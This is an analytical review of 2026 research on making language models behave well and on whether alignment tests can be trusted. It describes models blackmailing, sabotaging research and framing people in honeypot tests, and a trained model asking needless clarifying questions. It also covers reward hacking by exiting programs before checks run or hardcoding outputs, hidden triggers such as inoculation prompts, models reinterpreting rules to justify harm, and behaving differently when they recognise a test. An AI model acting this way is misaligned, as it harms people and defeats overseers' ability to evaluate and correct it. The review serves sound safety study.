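In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways to reduce such misbehavior in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They averaged the results of three honeypot tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 finished pretraining before Anthropic published its research on these scenarios, so it could not have learned about them during pretraining.

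Researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 near-copies of the alignment tests, keeping only transcripts in which the model behaved well. Misbehavior fell from 22% to 15%, a small improvement given that every example showed the right decision. They then generated new responses to the same kind of scenarios with extra instructions in the prompt, and deleted those instructions before training. In these responses, the model reached the same decisions but reasoned more about its ethical obligations. Training on these responses reduced misbehavior to about 3%.

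In the other main training set, each conversation has a user who faces a dilemma and asks for advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defenses should be able to disrupt without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains the tradeoffs, and suggests who should decide. This training set contained no honeypots. The AI isn't under threat in these conversations and has no harmful action to take.

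| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehavior on honeypot tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Near-copies, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies with more ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Near-copies with more ethical reasoning, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, without the step that improved the users' questions | 2% |
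| Advice, without the final rewriting of the responses | 19% |

The advice set matched the largest set of near-copies with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on it also did better than the models trained on near-copies on a broader automated assessment of misbehavior. Results from Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest why the broader assessment matters. Anthropic trained that model on near-copies and its blackmail rate came close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. This resembles the shallow generalization that murder mysteries produced in Olmo 3, and a good honeypot score alone would not have revealed it.

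### Reasons or better responses?

Kutasov and colleagues hypothesized that the advice set works because it "teaches ethical reasoning, not just correct answers". The 19% in the bottom row seems to support this, but it also fits other explanations. In the final step, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant section of its constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave) and rewrote the response to fit that section better. Without that step, the training set still consisted of advice about dilemmas, but misbehavior stayed close to its starting level, so neither the topic nor the advice format was enough to lower it much.

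Rewriting a response might add reasons, but it might also correct bad advice, soften the tone, or make the response defer more to human judgment. To isolate the effect of the reasons, researchers would need a second set of responses with equally good advice but no explanations, and a third with explanations of the same length that are irrelevant to the decision.

Distillation, in which a model learns to behave without a prompt the way it or another model behaves with one, could also explain the gains. The most successful instructions for the near-copies described an AI that is deeply opposed to deception and to breaking established rules, and that leaves final decisions to humans. Any model that followed those instructions would pass all three honeypot tests. Training on the responses may therefore have taught the model to act as if it always had those instructions, whether or not it understood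 the reasons behind them.

Distillation and ethical reasoning should lead to different behavior when following the rules is harmful. Suppose a company's guidelines let managers read employees' medical files. A model that had only absorbed the instruction to respect guidelines would probably help a manager read the files, while one that had learned why people value privacy should at least object. The three honeypot tests can't distinguish these models, because obeying the rules is the right choice in all three.

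The advice set was also more similar to the tests than its format suggests. To produce it, the researchers gave a model a summary of the worrying behavior (a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests) and asked for relevant principles from the constitution. In many of the resulting examples, the user could reach a reasonable goal by violating norms or getting around oversight, and a model faces the same temptation in a honeypot. The tests therefore raise much the same moral question as the advice set, although acting is a real change from advising.

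Another of their experiments shows that format does affect conduct. Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models had been chat in which the model had no tools, such as one for sending email. When the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to some chat-based training tasks, honeypot scores improved faster, even though the tools were never useful for those tasks. Part of the original problem may therefore have been that the model associated good conduct with plain chat. That can't explain why the advice set worked, because the advice set was also plain chat.

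Google DeepMind reported similar results in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, after training Gemini 3 Flash on advice conversations written in much the same way. Scores improved on all four safety tests, which included long conversations with a simulated user who had delusions. The team suspects that the critique-and-rewrite stage matters most, though it ran few experiments that removed one ingredient at a time.

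The team also found that a training set meant to teach a value can teach a habit instead. To teach "appropriate agency", they generated examples in which the model asked for clarification of vague requests. Each example was sensible, but the trained model then asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" That model would have scored very well on a test made up only of vague requests.

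### Knowing what Claude values

On the research-sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, although the rate was still high under the name Claude. Kutasov and colleagues infer that under another name the model partly drops its trained character and draws on what it learned about AIs in pretraining, including the many hostile ones in science fiction. The AI's name makes no difference to whether sabotage is wrong, so repeating this comparison after the advice training would be a good test of whether the model had learned a principle or a fact about how Claude behaves.

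Based on this explanation, they tried synthetic document training, which is further training on machine-written articles and stories meant to give a model a belief or a picture of itself. They wrote articles about the constitution and stories about AIs that act in accordance with it. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories were specifically about blackmail. These documents resemble the test much less than near-copies do, so simple imitation of the right action is a poor explanation for the drop.

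Gains on new alignment tests don't establish that the models adopted the values in the documents. Models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, and the researchers take this as a sign that those models had internalized the constitution to some extent. But the models had trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents, so recall and behavior could both have improved for other reasons. In Google DeepMind's early attempts, document training improved recall of the desired traits before it reliably changed how the model behaved in conversation.

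Kutasov and colleagues found a related gap in models' self-reports. A model answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think. The gap remained after further training on high-quality conversations, and even in Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers conclude that the model still doesn't fully identify with the character the documents describe. Self-reports are weak evidence about motives, but this result at least shows that a model can describe Claude's values without consistently presenting them as its own.

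The researchers don't fully understand why the methods work, and they ran most experiments on small and medium-sized Claude models. They don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating, and they say that a 0% misbehavior rate on their tests doesn't guarantee safety elsewhere. In a follow-up to its original research, Anthropic reports substantial progress on the blackmail tests but also describes concerning behavior by AI agents in newly invented deployments.

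### One set of cheese preferences, two values

A more direct test of whether explanations matter keeps the examples of behavior the same and changes only the explanation. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment about cheese that does this. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and a model spec is a document that sets out how a model should behave.

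The experiment used two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta. One copy trained on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable, accessible things, and the other on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American culture. Both then trained on the same chats, in which the assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie.

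The first model went on to prefer more affordable items in art, transportation and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The chats were the same, so the difference must come from the documents. The result held on average over four training runs. This is good evidence that earlier training can determine which lesson a model draws from ambiguous examples.

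The documents might also have changed the models' opinions directly, without affecting what they learned from the chats. Some documents in the released *Model Spec Midtraining* data are written as if by Llama, including a review of a Monterey Jack cheese. A model trained on many documents about Llama's love of American food might become more pro-American before it is trained on any chats. Li and colleagues checked for this and found that documents alone had a weaker effect than documents and chats together.

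Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and measured the combined effect more strictly. Let T be how strongly a model shows the value. The effect of the documents on learning from the chats is

T(documents and chats) − T(chats only) − T(documents only) + T(neither).

Suppose a model takes the pro-American side 40% of the time with neither the chats nor the documents, 42% with the chats alone and 55% with the documents alone. If the two effects simply add up, the model should reach 57% with both, and the formula gives zero. If it reaches 70%, the formula gives 13 points, which means the documents changed what the model learned from the chats.

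Baines and colleagues tested six models on two values, which gave twelve results. Six were clearly positive, one was marginally positive, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed a strong combined effect for the pro-American documents (0.16) but none for the affordability documents. Three of the models that had read the pro-American documents were more pro-American without the cheese chats than with them. Baines and colleagues ran training only once for each result and had to reconstruct parts of the method, so some of the inconsistency could be noise. Still, the direct influence of the documents was much more reliable than their influence on how the models interpreted the chats.

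The content of the explanation may also matter. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, Li and colleagues found that documents had to present the behavior as a consequence of the value, and that mentioning the two together wasn't enough.

A person who understands why a rule exists can usually tell a good explanation of it from a bad one. In this experiment, two different invented explanations of the same preferences both worked. The models learned to extend whichever one they had read, and the experiment gave them no way to judge whether it was right.

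### Explanations and extra rules

Li and colleagues then applied the method to honeypot tests. They wrote a spec about self-preservation that draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence and explains, among other things, how fear of termination can distort judgment. They trained models on documents about this spec, then on ordinary conversations in which an assistant followed it. In the tests, the models acted as email agents that discovered they might be replaced.

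| Training | Misbehavior, Qwen2.5-32B | Misbehavior, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor spec-based conversations | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The documents account for most of the improvement in Qwen2.5 but only 7 of the 47 points in Qwen3, where the conversations alone had already reduced misbehavior to 14%. When Baines and colleagues retested the released models, they measured misbehavior rates of 3.3% for Qwen2.5 and 10.7% for Qwen3 after both stages. Qwen3's rate with the conversations alone was still 14.0%, so the documents contributed only about 3 points. With enough conversations, Qwen3's rate fell almost to zero with or without the documents, so the test could no longer show what they added.

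Li and colleagues tested whether explanations were responsible by comparing three specs built on the same five rules. The first had only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third was as long as the second but had more detailed rules instead of explanations. They trained on the same amount of text for each spec.

Both longer specs reduced misbehavior. A model can therefore do better on a new test because its training covered more cases, without learning why the rules exist. This could also apply to the first study, because the constitution that Claude used for rewriting contains both guidance and reasons.

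Explanations did have an advantage on one kind of error, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful action. For example, it might argue that its own deletion is an irreversible step, which the rules tell it to prevent. This reasoning appeared in 20% of cases for Qwen2.5 after training with the plain rules, 12% with the extra rules, and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. Someone who knows the purpose of a rule is less likely to turn it against that purpose, so this is the study's best evidence that the explanations did something the extra rules did not.

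Even this evidence comes from a spec whose explanations cover the same motives that the honeypots provoke. How long such effects last is also uncertain. In a different task, Baines and colleagues found that a small share of contrary examples in later training could override what the model had learned from the documents.

### When documents about bad AIs help too

If a model learns values from documents about well-behaved AIs, documents about badly behaved AIs should make it behave worse. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested this with a model about the size of its o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs choose the aligned action, and another trained on the same amount of text in which AIs choose the misaligned action. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then learned to reason by training on math, coding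 and question-answering tasks, with no safety training.

The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had based many of them on the questions in a multiple-choice test, generating several documents for each question about an AI in a similar situation. On that test, the three copies scored in the expected order, with the copy trained on documents about good AIs highest and the one trained on documents about bad AIs lowest. The differences were smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook, which were slightly less similar to the documents.

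The differences between the copy of the model trained on documents about good AIs and the copy trained on documents about bad AIs mostly disappeared on tests that looked less like the documents. The chat tests covered topics including deception, harmful advice and following OpenAI's model spec. On all but two of them, these copies scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a third copy trained on neither set of documents. The documents about good AIs helped more on a blackmail test, and the documents about bad AIs helped more on a broad test of concern for human well-being. In tests where the models worked as agents, all three copies had similar average scores.

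OpenAI's researchers suggest that both sets of documents made AI alignment more salient to the model. A model trained on thousands of accounts of AIs facing moral choices may recognize such a choice more readily, whatever those AIs decided.

Comparing documents about good AIs with documents about bad AIs separates the effect of reading about the topic from the effect of learned values. Suppose that reading about the topic changes a score by t, and that the AIs' conduct in the documents raises it by v if good and lowers it by v if bad. Documents about good AIs then change the score by t + v, and documents about bad AIs change it by t − v. If the first set raises the score by 10 points and the second by 8, then t is 9 and v is only 1. A researcher who tested only the documents about good AIs would see a gain of 10 points and might credit all of it to the AIs' values.

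The calculation assumes that bad examples harm a model as much as good examples help it, which may be false. People can learn what is wrong with fraud from a book about fraudsters. Some of OpenAI's documents about bad AIs were news articles that discussed the implications of the AI's choice, so a model could have learned to avoid the conduct they described. It would then have learned something about values from both sets. Training a model on documents about AI that don't involve moral choices would help to distinguish these possibilities.

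OpenAI's result also doesn't show that Anthropic's documents worked through salience, because the experiments differed in several ways.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the documents | Fictional AIs making a good or bad choice | Claude's constitution, and stories about AIs that act in accordance with it |
| Relation to the tests | Many written around one test's questions | Not aimed at the honeypot tests |
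| Later training | Reasoning, with no safety training | General chat, with safety training in some experiments |
| Largest amount of text | About 340 million tokens | About 350 million tokens |

The amount of text is about the same in both cases, so it probably doesn't explain why the effect faded in only one of them. The content is a more likely explanation. Anthropic's documents describe a particular character and its reasons in detail, and the model later plays that character. There is less reason to expect a model trained on documents about a fictional AI called Astra to behave like Astra. The later training could matter just as much, since OpenAI deliberately left out anything that would have reinforced the documents.

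Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared their documents with no documents and with the same information in chat form. They didn't test equally rich documents about an AI with different values, so we can't tell how much of the improvement those would have produced. The cheese experiment is less open to this objection, because a greater interest in cheese can't explain why one model came to favor affordable things and the other American ones.

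### Rewarding traits

OpenAI's other study trained the desired behavior directly. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) chose fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (openness to correction). They had a language model write difficult conversations for each trait in twelve fields, including medicine, law and engineering, with criteria for a good response. These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data. They also trained a baseline model on standard data alone, using the same amount of computing power.

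The trained model beat the baseline on 44 of 53 other evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 points. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant. In OpenAI's blog version, Jagadeesh and colleagues say the training seemed to shift broader behavior and may reinforce general traits "rather than merely teaching models to succeed on a narrow benchmark".

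One of their controls addresses salience well. They trained another model on the same 5% of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven. Both were trained on the same dilemmas, so exposure to the topic can't explain the difference.

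Two further experiments tested whether the gains depended on the training and the evaluations sharing a subject. A model whose trait conversations excluded health and science still improved on health evaluations. Another model, trained only on health conversations, beat the baseline on 17 of 19 non-health evaluations. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. Knowing more about health can't explain that gain, because coding has so little to do with medicine.

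But in both experiments, training on a different subject still involved traits that the tests measure. A model rewarded for admitting uncertainty about a diagnosis is practicing honesty, which many of the evaluations test. The full set of conversations was even closer to the tests. One of its twelve fields was AI and alignment research, and its description of corrigibility included accepting shutdown and preserving human oversight. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that training and evaluations may share underlying features, and they see this as part of their hypothesis that a few broad traits influence many kinds of conduct.

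### How independent are 53 evaluations?

If a few traits influence many evaluations, then 53 results are not 53 separate pieces of evidence. To look for shared traits, Jagadeesh and colleagues measured how scores on 33 alignment evaluations rose and fell together across thirteen OpenAI models. The average correlation was 0.107, which is weak but more than chance would produce. For an average over n measurements with a typical correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent measurements is roughly

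n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

If the 53 gains were correlated to the same degree, they would count as about eight independent gains. That would still be good evidence of a broad change, but it wouldn't show what had changed. A general increase in caution or in skill could raise many scores at once. The trained model also did better than the baseline on tests of graduate-level science and software engineering.

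The graders may be less independent than the evaluations. During training, the model learned to satisfy criteria for qualities such as making its assumptions visible. If the graders of other evaluations also favor responses that sound careful, the model could score better by sounding careful. Different questions and formats wouldn't remove this shared preference, just as using three benchmarks didn't remove the effect of format in Lyu's study, because all three used the same answer extractor. The problem is smaller for the health evaluations because physicians wrote the criteria.

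Impossible coding tasks almost entirely avoid the problem of models scoring well by sounding careful. No honest program can pass their checks, so a model that passes must have cheated. The large gain on these tasks is therefore some of the strongest evidence in the study, but the size of the effect is uncertain. When the researchers used impossible coding tasks to test whether a monitor could detect misbehavior, the model trained on all twelve fields misbehaved in 47.3% of cases, compared with 49.7% for the baseline.

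Refusals explain another part of the gains. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. When the researchers looked only at cases in which neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Seven of those 20 evaluations, though, measured traits that the model had trained on directly. The average gain was 0.20 on those seven and 0.06 on the other thirteen, and it was close to zero on two of the most relevant (0.002 for scheming and −0.003 for deception in the model's written reasoning). Refusing can be the right response to a harmful request, so leaving out refusals may exclude the cases where the training helped most. But the results on those two evaluations give little sign that the model behaved more honestly when it went ahead with a task.

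The trained model was also harder to push into giving bad medical guidance. When a prompt told the models to give it, the baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt that asked for careful medical guidance helped both models about equally, so the trained model hadn't simply become less responsive to instructions. This resistance is useful whatever its cause, but a strong habit of giving safe medical answers would produce it just as a commitment to patients' welfare would.

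Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real conversations with OpenAI's models, and these look less like tests. The trained model did better on 14 of the sixteen, so its improvement wasn't limited to artificial scenarios. But its average gain on the sixteen was 3.6 points, which means the other 37 must have averaged about 11.5. The gap may come from differences in difficulty or subject, but we would also expect a gap in this direction if the model behaved better when a prompt looked like a test.

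## Can a model pass the alignment tests and have learned something else?

A model may behave better when a prompt looks like a test than when it doesn't. Developers usually can't check this thoroughly, because they don't know exactly what their training has taught the model. Several research teams have therefore deliberately taught a model something specific, run the usual tests, and compared the results with the model's behavior in situations where that training should matter.

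### Poisonous fish recipes

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without mentioning them. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of misconduct produces worse misconduct in many other settings.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three well-known remedies. Developers can mix harmless examples into the training data, train the model on harmless examples afterward, or use inoculation prompting, which adds to the bad examples an instruction that makes the behavior look acceptable.

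To test mixing, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth of the recipes were for fish dishes and included a poisonous ingredient, while the rest had no fish and were harmless. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions and a second version of each that mentioned fish or the sea.

The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip. The recipes had nothing to do with money or boredom, so the model had generalized well beyond cooking, but only in settings connected with the sea.

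The effect was larger when the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. They asked the eight questions once as usual and once with an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompt look more like the coding examples.

| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Misaligned answers, usual questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
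| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even when only one training example in ten was ordinary chat, the models looked nearly normal on the usual questions. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment because the models misbehave only when the prompt contains a cue from the training data.

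Training on harmless examples afterward worked much better. GPT-4o trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful chats gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. In the Python format, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, or roughly ten out of 2,400 (eight questions, with 100 answers to each from each of three trained copies). The original GPT-4o gave none, so a little misalignment remained, mainly on two of the eight questions.

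### Triggers that nobody would guess

Inoculation prompting is meant to give bad training examples an innocent explanation. If an instruction tells the model to be malicious, then writing malicious code is just following the instruction, and training on that code should be less likely to make the model malicious in general. Dubiński and colleagues added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every example of insecure code and trained GPT-4.1 on the result. When tested without any instruction, the model looked aligned.

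The model gave misaligned answers again when the researchers gave it other instructions. The inoculation prompt had this effect, and so did instructions to be honest or "maximally truth-seeking". Up to 31% of its answers were misaligned. The benign instructions had no such effect on the original model or on a model trained on secure code.

In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, all in an unusual format. When the researchers used that format to ask the model its name, it answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Adding the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training almost eliminated this when the test included no instruction. With the same prompt in the test, the rate was close to 100%. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona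 back in a substantial share of answers. If the model had learned the meaning of the inoculation prompt, a similarly worded instruction with the opposite meaning should not have had this effect, so the wording itself was probably part of the trigger.

The effect was weaker when the training was more like what leading developers do. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own responses instead of another model's, misaligned answers under the exact inoculation prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6%, and benign variants of the prompt no longer triggered any. In an experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, adding written reasoning to the training examples helped lower the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. These were still small fine-tuning experiments, and the researchers didn't test full reinforcement learning.

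### Why more questions of the same kind don't help

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit bad training examples by becoming worse in general or by becoming worse only when a feature of those examples is present. Mixing ordinary chat into the training data discourages general bad behavior, since a model that behaves badly everywhere will fit the chat examples poorly. But it does little to discourage bad behavior tied to the feature, because the chat examples don't contain it.

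Let c be the share of test prompts that contain the cue, m₁ the rate of misconduct with the cue, and m₀ the rate without it. The expected rate on the test is

c × m₁ + (1 − c) × m₀.

On a generic test, c is 0, so the test measures only m₀. A model with m₀ = 0 and m₁ = 0.22 therefore gets the same score as a model that never misbehaves. A longer test gives a more precise estimate of m₀ but no information about m₁. If 1% of the model's conversations after release contained the cue, and the 0.22 rate still held, the model would misbehave in about one conversation in 450.

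A broader test helps only if it includes the cue. The researchers knew to ask about the sea because they had written the recipes. A developer who didn't know that poisonous fish recipes were in the training data would have little reason to ask about fishing trips.

Some cues are easier to find, such as whether the model is chatting or acting as an agent. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks, then gave it safety training on chat-like prompts. As Dubiński and colleagues recount, misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent. This difference is broad enough that testers thought to check both settings. The case is also closer to ordinary practice, because nobody had written bad examples containing a special feature for the model to learn.

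### A belief that passed eleven tests

Synthetic documents can leave a similar gap between a model's answers and its later behavior. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learn to reward hack can also become misaligned in other ways. Developers can prevent this wider misalignment with an inoculation prompt, which presents the hacks as acceptable during that training. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether synthetic documents could have the same effect in advance, so that developers wouldn't have to change the later training.

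They generated about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses in their tests. One was a history of AI safety in which reward hacking, once feared, had become the basis of trustworthy AI. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on an equal mix of these documents and ordinary text.

They then checked whether the model believed the message, using eleven tests in four groups:

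- direct questions about reward hacking, both multiple-choice and open-ended;
- tasks and reasoning that involved the belief only indirectly;
- challenges to the belief, including hostile instructions, self-criticism and a debate over several turns;
- judgments of reward-hacking solutions like those it would later learn to produce.

The model showed the belief much more than the original Llama did in all four groups. Most of the tests came from a 2025 study by Stewart Slocum and colleagues on how deeply models believe facts from synthetic documents. By Jose and Stastny's summary, that study found that implanted beliefs carried over to related contexts, withstood hostile prompting and often had internal representations similar to those of real knowledge. As few as 5 million tokens were enough to implant a belief. Jose and Stastny used 40 times as many, and their model had accepted the message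 by the same behavioral standards.

Next, they trained the model to reward hack on 103 programming problems, changing the automatic checks to contradict the task. The model could pass by ending the program before the checks ran or by writing the expected outputs directly into its code. By the end of training, models with and without the documents hacked nearly every time.

The misalignment measure was the average of ten scores. Eight came from conversations that another AI staged to draw out misconduct. The other two came from honeypot tests in which the model could use blackmail to keep a monitoring system from being introduced, or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

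Models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that never learned to hack. If the model's belief had worked like that prompt, the score should have stayed low. But the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than all five runs without them, which scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the chance that those four runs would all score highest would be 1 in 126, or about 0.008.

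The documents had already raised the score on the blackmail test before the model learned to hack, so hacking did not cause the whole difference. But the separation remained statistically significant when Jose and Stastny left that test out, and the models with documents scored higher on each of the ten measures.

The eleven tests measured what the model would say and approve of at the time, but not how the belief would affect what it learned next. In people, the two usually go together. Someone who sincerely thinks that exploiting a faulty test helps whoever wrote it can do it for weeks without coming to see themselves as dishonest. Llama's answers suggested that kind of sincerity, but its later conduct did not.

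### New associations and old ones

To check whether 56,000 documents were too few to affect later learning, Jose and Stastny wrote about 19,000 on a different theme, describing reward hackers as consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. Training Llama on these documents or teaching it to hack had little effect alone on how often it gave consequentialist reasons in answers to ethical questions. When Llama was trained on the documents and then learned to hack, it gave such reasons far more often.

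Documents can therefore influence what a model learns later. Jose and Stastny attribute the difference to the associations Llama already had. Llama did not strongly associate hacking with consequentialism, so the documents could create that association. It probably did associate hacking with bad character, from pretraining on hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens, and 200 million tokens of documents were not enough to override this. The documents may even have strengthened the association by mentioning hacking so often. This account also fits the experiment in which documents created a new association between a taste for certain cheeses and American values.

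However, the experiment that succeeded measured the reasons a model gave for its answers, while the one that failed mostly measured how a model behaved in staged situations. In both experiments, documents changed what Llama said about its beliefs. The different results could therefore be partly due to the difference between what a model says and what it does, rather than the difference between new and old associations. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that their distinction between new and old associations is a simplification, since the idea that hacking is helpful is itself a new association.

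They also used one model, one set of coding problems and a form of fine-tuning that changes relatively few parameters. They expect that companies' constitution training may use more text and be more effective. Their result is therefore weak evidence that constitution training fails in the same way, but much stronger evidence that the eleven tests could not have ruled out such a failure.

### Training that rewards breaking the rules

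Khursheed, Morris and Roger tested a fuller version of character training in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026). They taught gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, a constitution of five rules, including avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. The training combined synthetic documents, example conversations and reinforcement learning, and the model learned the rules fairly well. For instance, when harmful requests were rewritten as math problems, the character-trained models answered them less often than the original model did.

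They then used reinforcement learning to reward that behavior. The original model gave harmful answers to 8% of the rewritten requests before this training and 82% after 60 steps. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then, and they caught up with the original model by step 120. When the researchers kept rewarding the models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65%.

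The rule against harm doesn't explain the delay, because a model whose constitution omitted it was about equally slow to learn the harmful answers. A researcher who saw only the delay might have attributed it to the model's concern about harm, when some more general effect of the training was responsible.

The models also differed in their written reasoning. In 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for example that a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". The figure was 34% for the original model after the same training. Khursheed and colleagues conclude that the character-trained models had learned to interpret their rules more narrowly rather than forgotten them.

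In the study by Li and colleagues, explaining the values behind a rule made this kind of reinterpretation less common. Khursheed and colleagues found little difference between three constitutions: one without reasons, one that told the model to follow the rules because they were in the constitution, and one that derived the rules from American interests. But the third gives a strange reason for not helping someone hurt people, namely that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. A model might well have gained more from reasons related to harm. The researchers also trained only one model per constitution, so they could have missed a modest difference.

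Enough training can remove almost anything from a network, including skills it clearly had, so we can't conclude that the models never learned the rules. Some of the character training also survived. After training that rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the character-trained models learned to cheat on similar tasks, but on simple writing tasks they still cheated about half as often as the original model. The result counts against the narrower claim that a model with good values will resist learning to act against them.

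### Knowing that it is a test

None of these models had to recognize a test to pass it. A model that recognizes tests can also score well by following the rule "behave well when someone is checking".

In a 2025 study of scheming, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, trained reasoning models not to take covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that their users should have. After this training, the models took far fewer covert actions on out-of-distribution tests. They also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested.

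*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that when researchers edited a model's reasoning to add or remove remarks about being tested, the rate of covert actions changed. This is causal evidence that recognizing a test affected the model's behavior, so recognition may well have contributed to the gain. It doesn't show how much of the gain recognition explains.

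Suppose a model acts covertly in 2% of cases when it recognizes a test and 14% when it doesn't. If it recognizes 20% of tests, its overall rate of covert action is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 14% = 11.6%. If training only raised recognition to 60%, the rate would fall to 6.8%, although the model would behave no better in either situation. If the rate fell to 1% with the same rise in recognition, that rise could explain at most 4.8 points of the 10.6-point drop, and the rest would have to come from better behavior in at least one of the two situations. To do this calculation for a real model, researchers need to know how often it recognizes tests, and they may not be able to learn this from its written reasoning.

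*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a 2025 study by Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem, who changed models' activations to make the models more or less aware of being tested. The effect on safety-related behavior differed in size and even direction between models, so no single correction for evaluation awareness will work for every model. A later comparison found that models that mention being tested tend to behave more safely, but something other than awareness may explain that correlation.

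### Awareness that a model doesn't mention

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) looked for recognition that never appears in a model's output. Their method uses two language models. The first receives the activations of the model under study at one point in a text and writes a description of them. The second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. The two train together to improve the reconstruction, so the descriptions should come to include whatever information the activations hold.

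In one transcript from a honeypot test, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail an engineer, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. However, a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how common this was, the researchers took 50 random points from each response and counted the response as aware if the description of any point mentioned a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as aware. On 7 of those 10, no response openly mentioned a test, so reading Claude's written reasoning would not have revealed the problem.

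A response counts as aware if even one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, so false alarms are a concern. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of responses would count as aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). When the researchers applied the method to 50 real coding sessions, it flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. Awareness rates close to 5% are therefore hard to distinguish from false alarms.

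The pattern across conditions is better evidence than any single rate. Measured awareness rose when the researchers pushed the model's activations toward a state associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed the other way. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all of them. But the method can miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less than the model openly expressed, probably because it sampled only 50 points in a response thousands of tokens long.

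Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a measured rate of 20% does not mean a model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time. Their descriptions also contain many false details. Even a perfect measurement of awareness would not show how much of Claude's good behavior depended on it. Claude may have recognized the blackmail scenario as a test and still declined for the reasons it gave.

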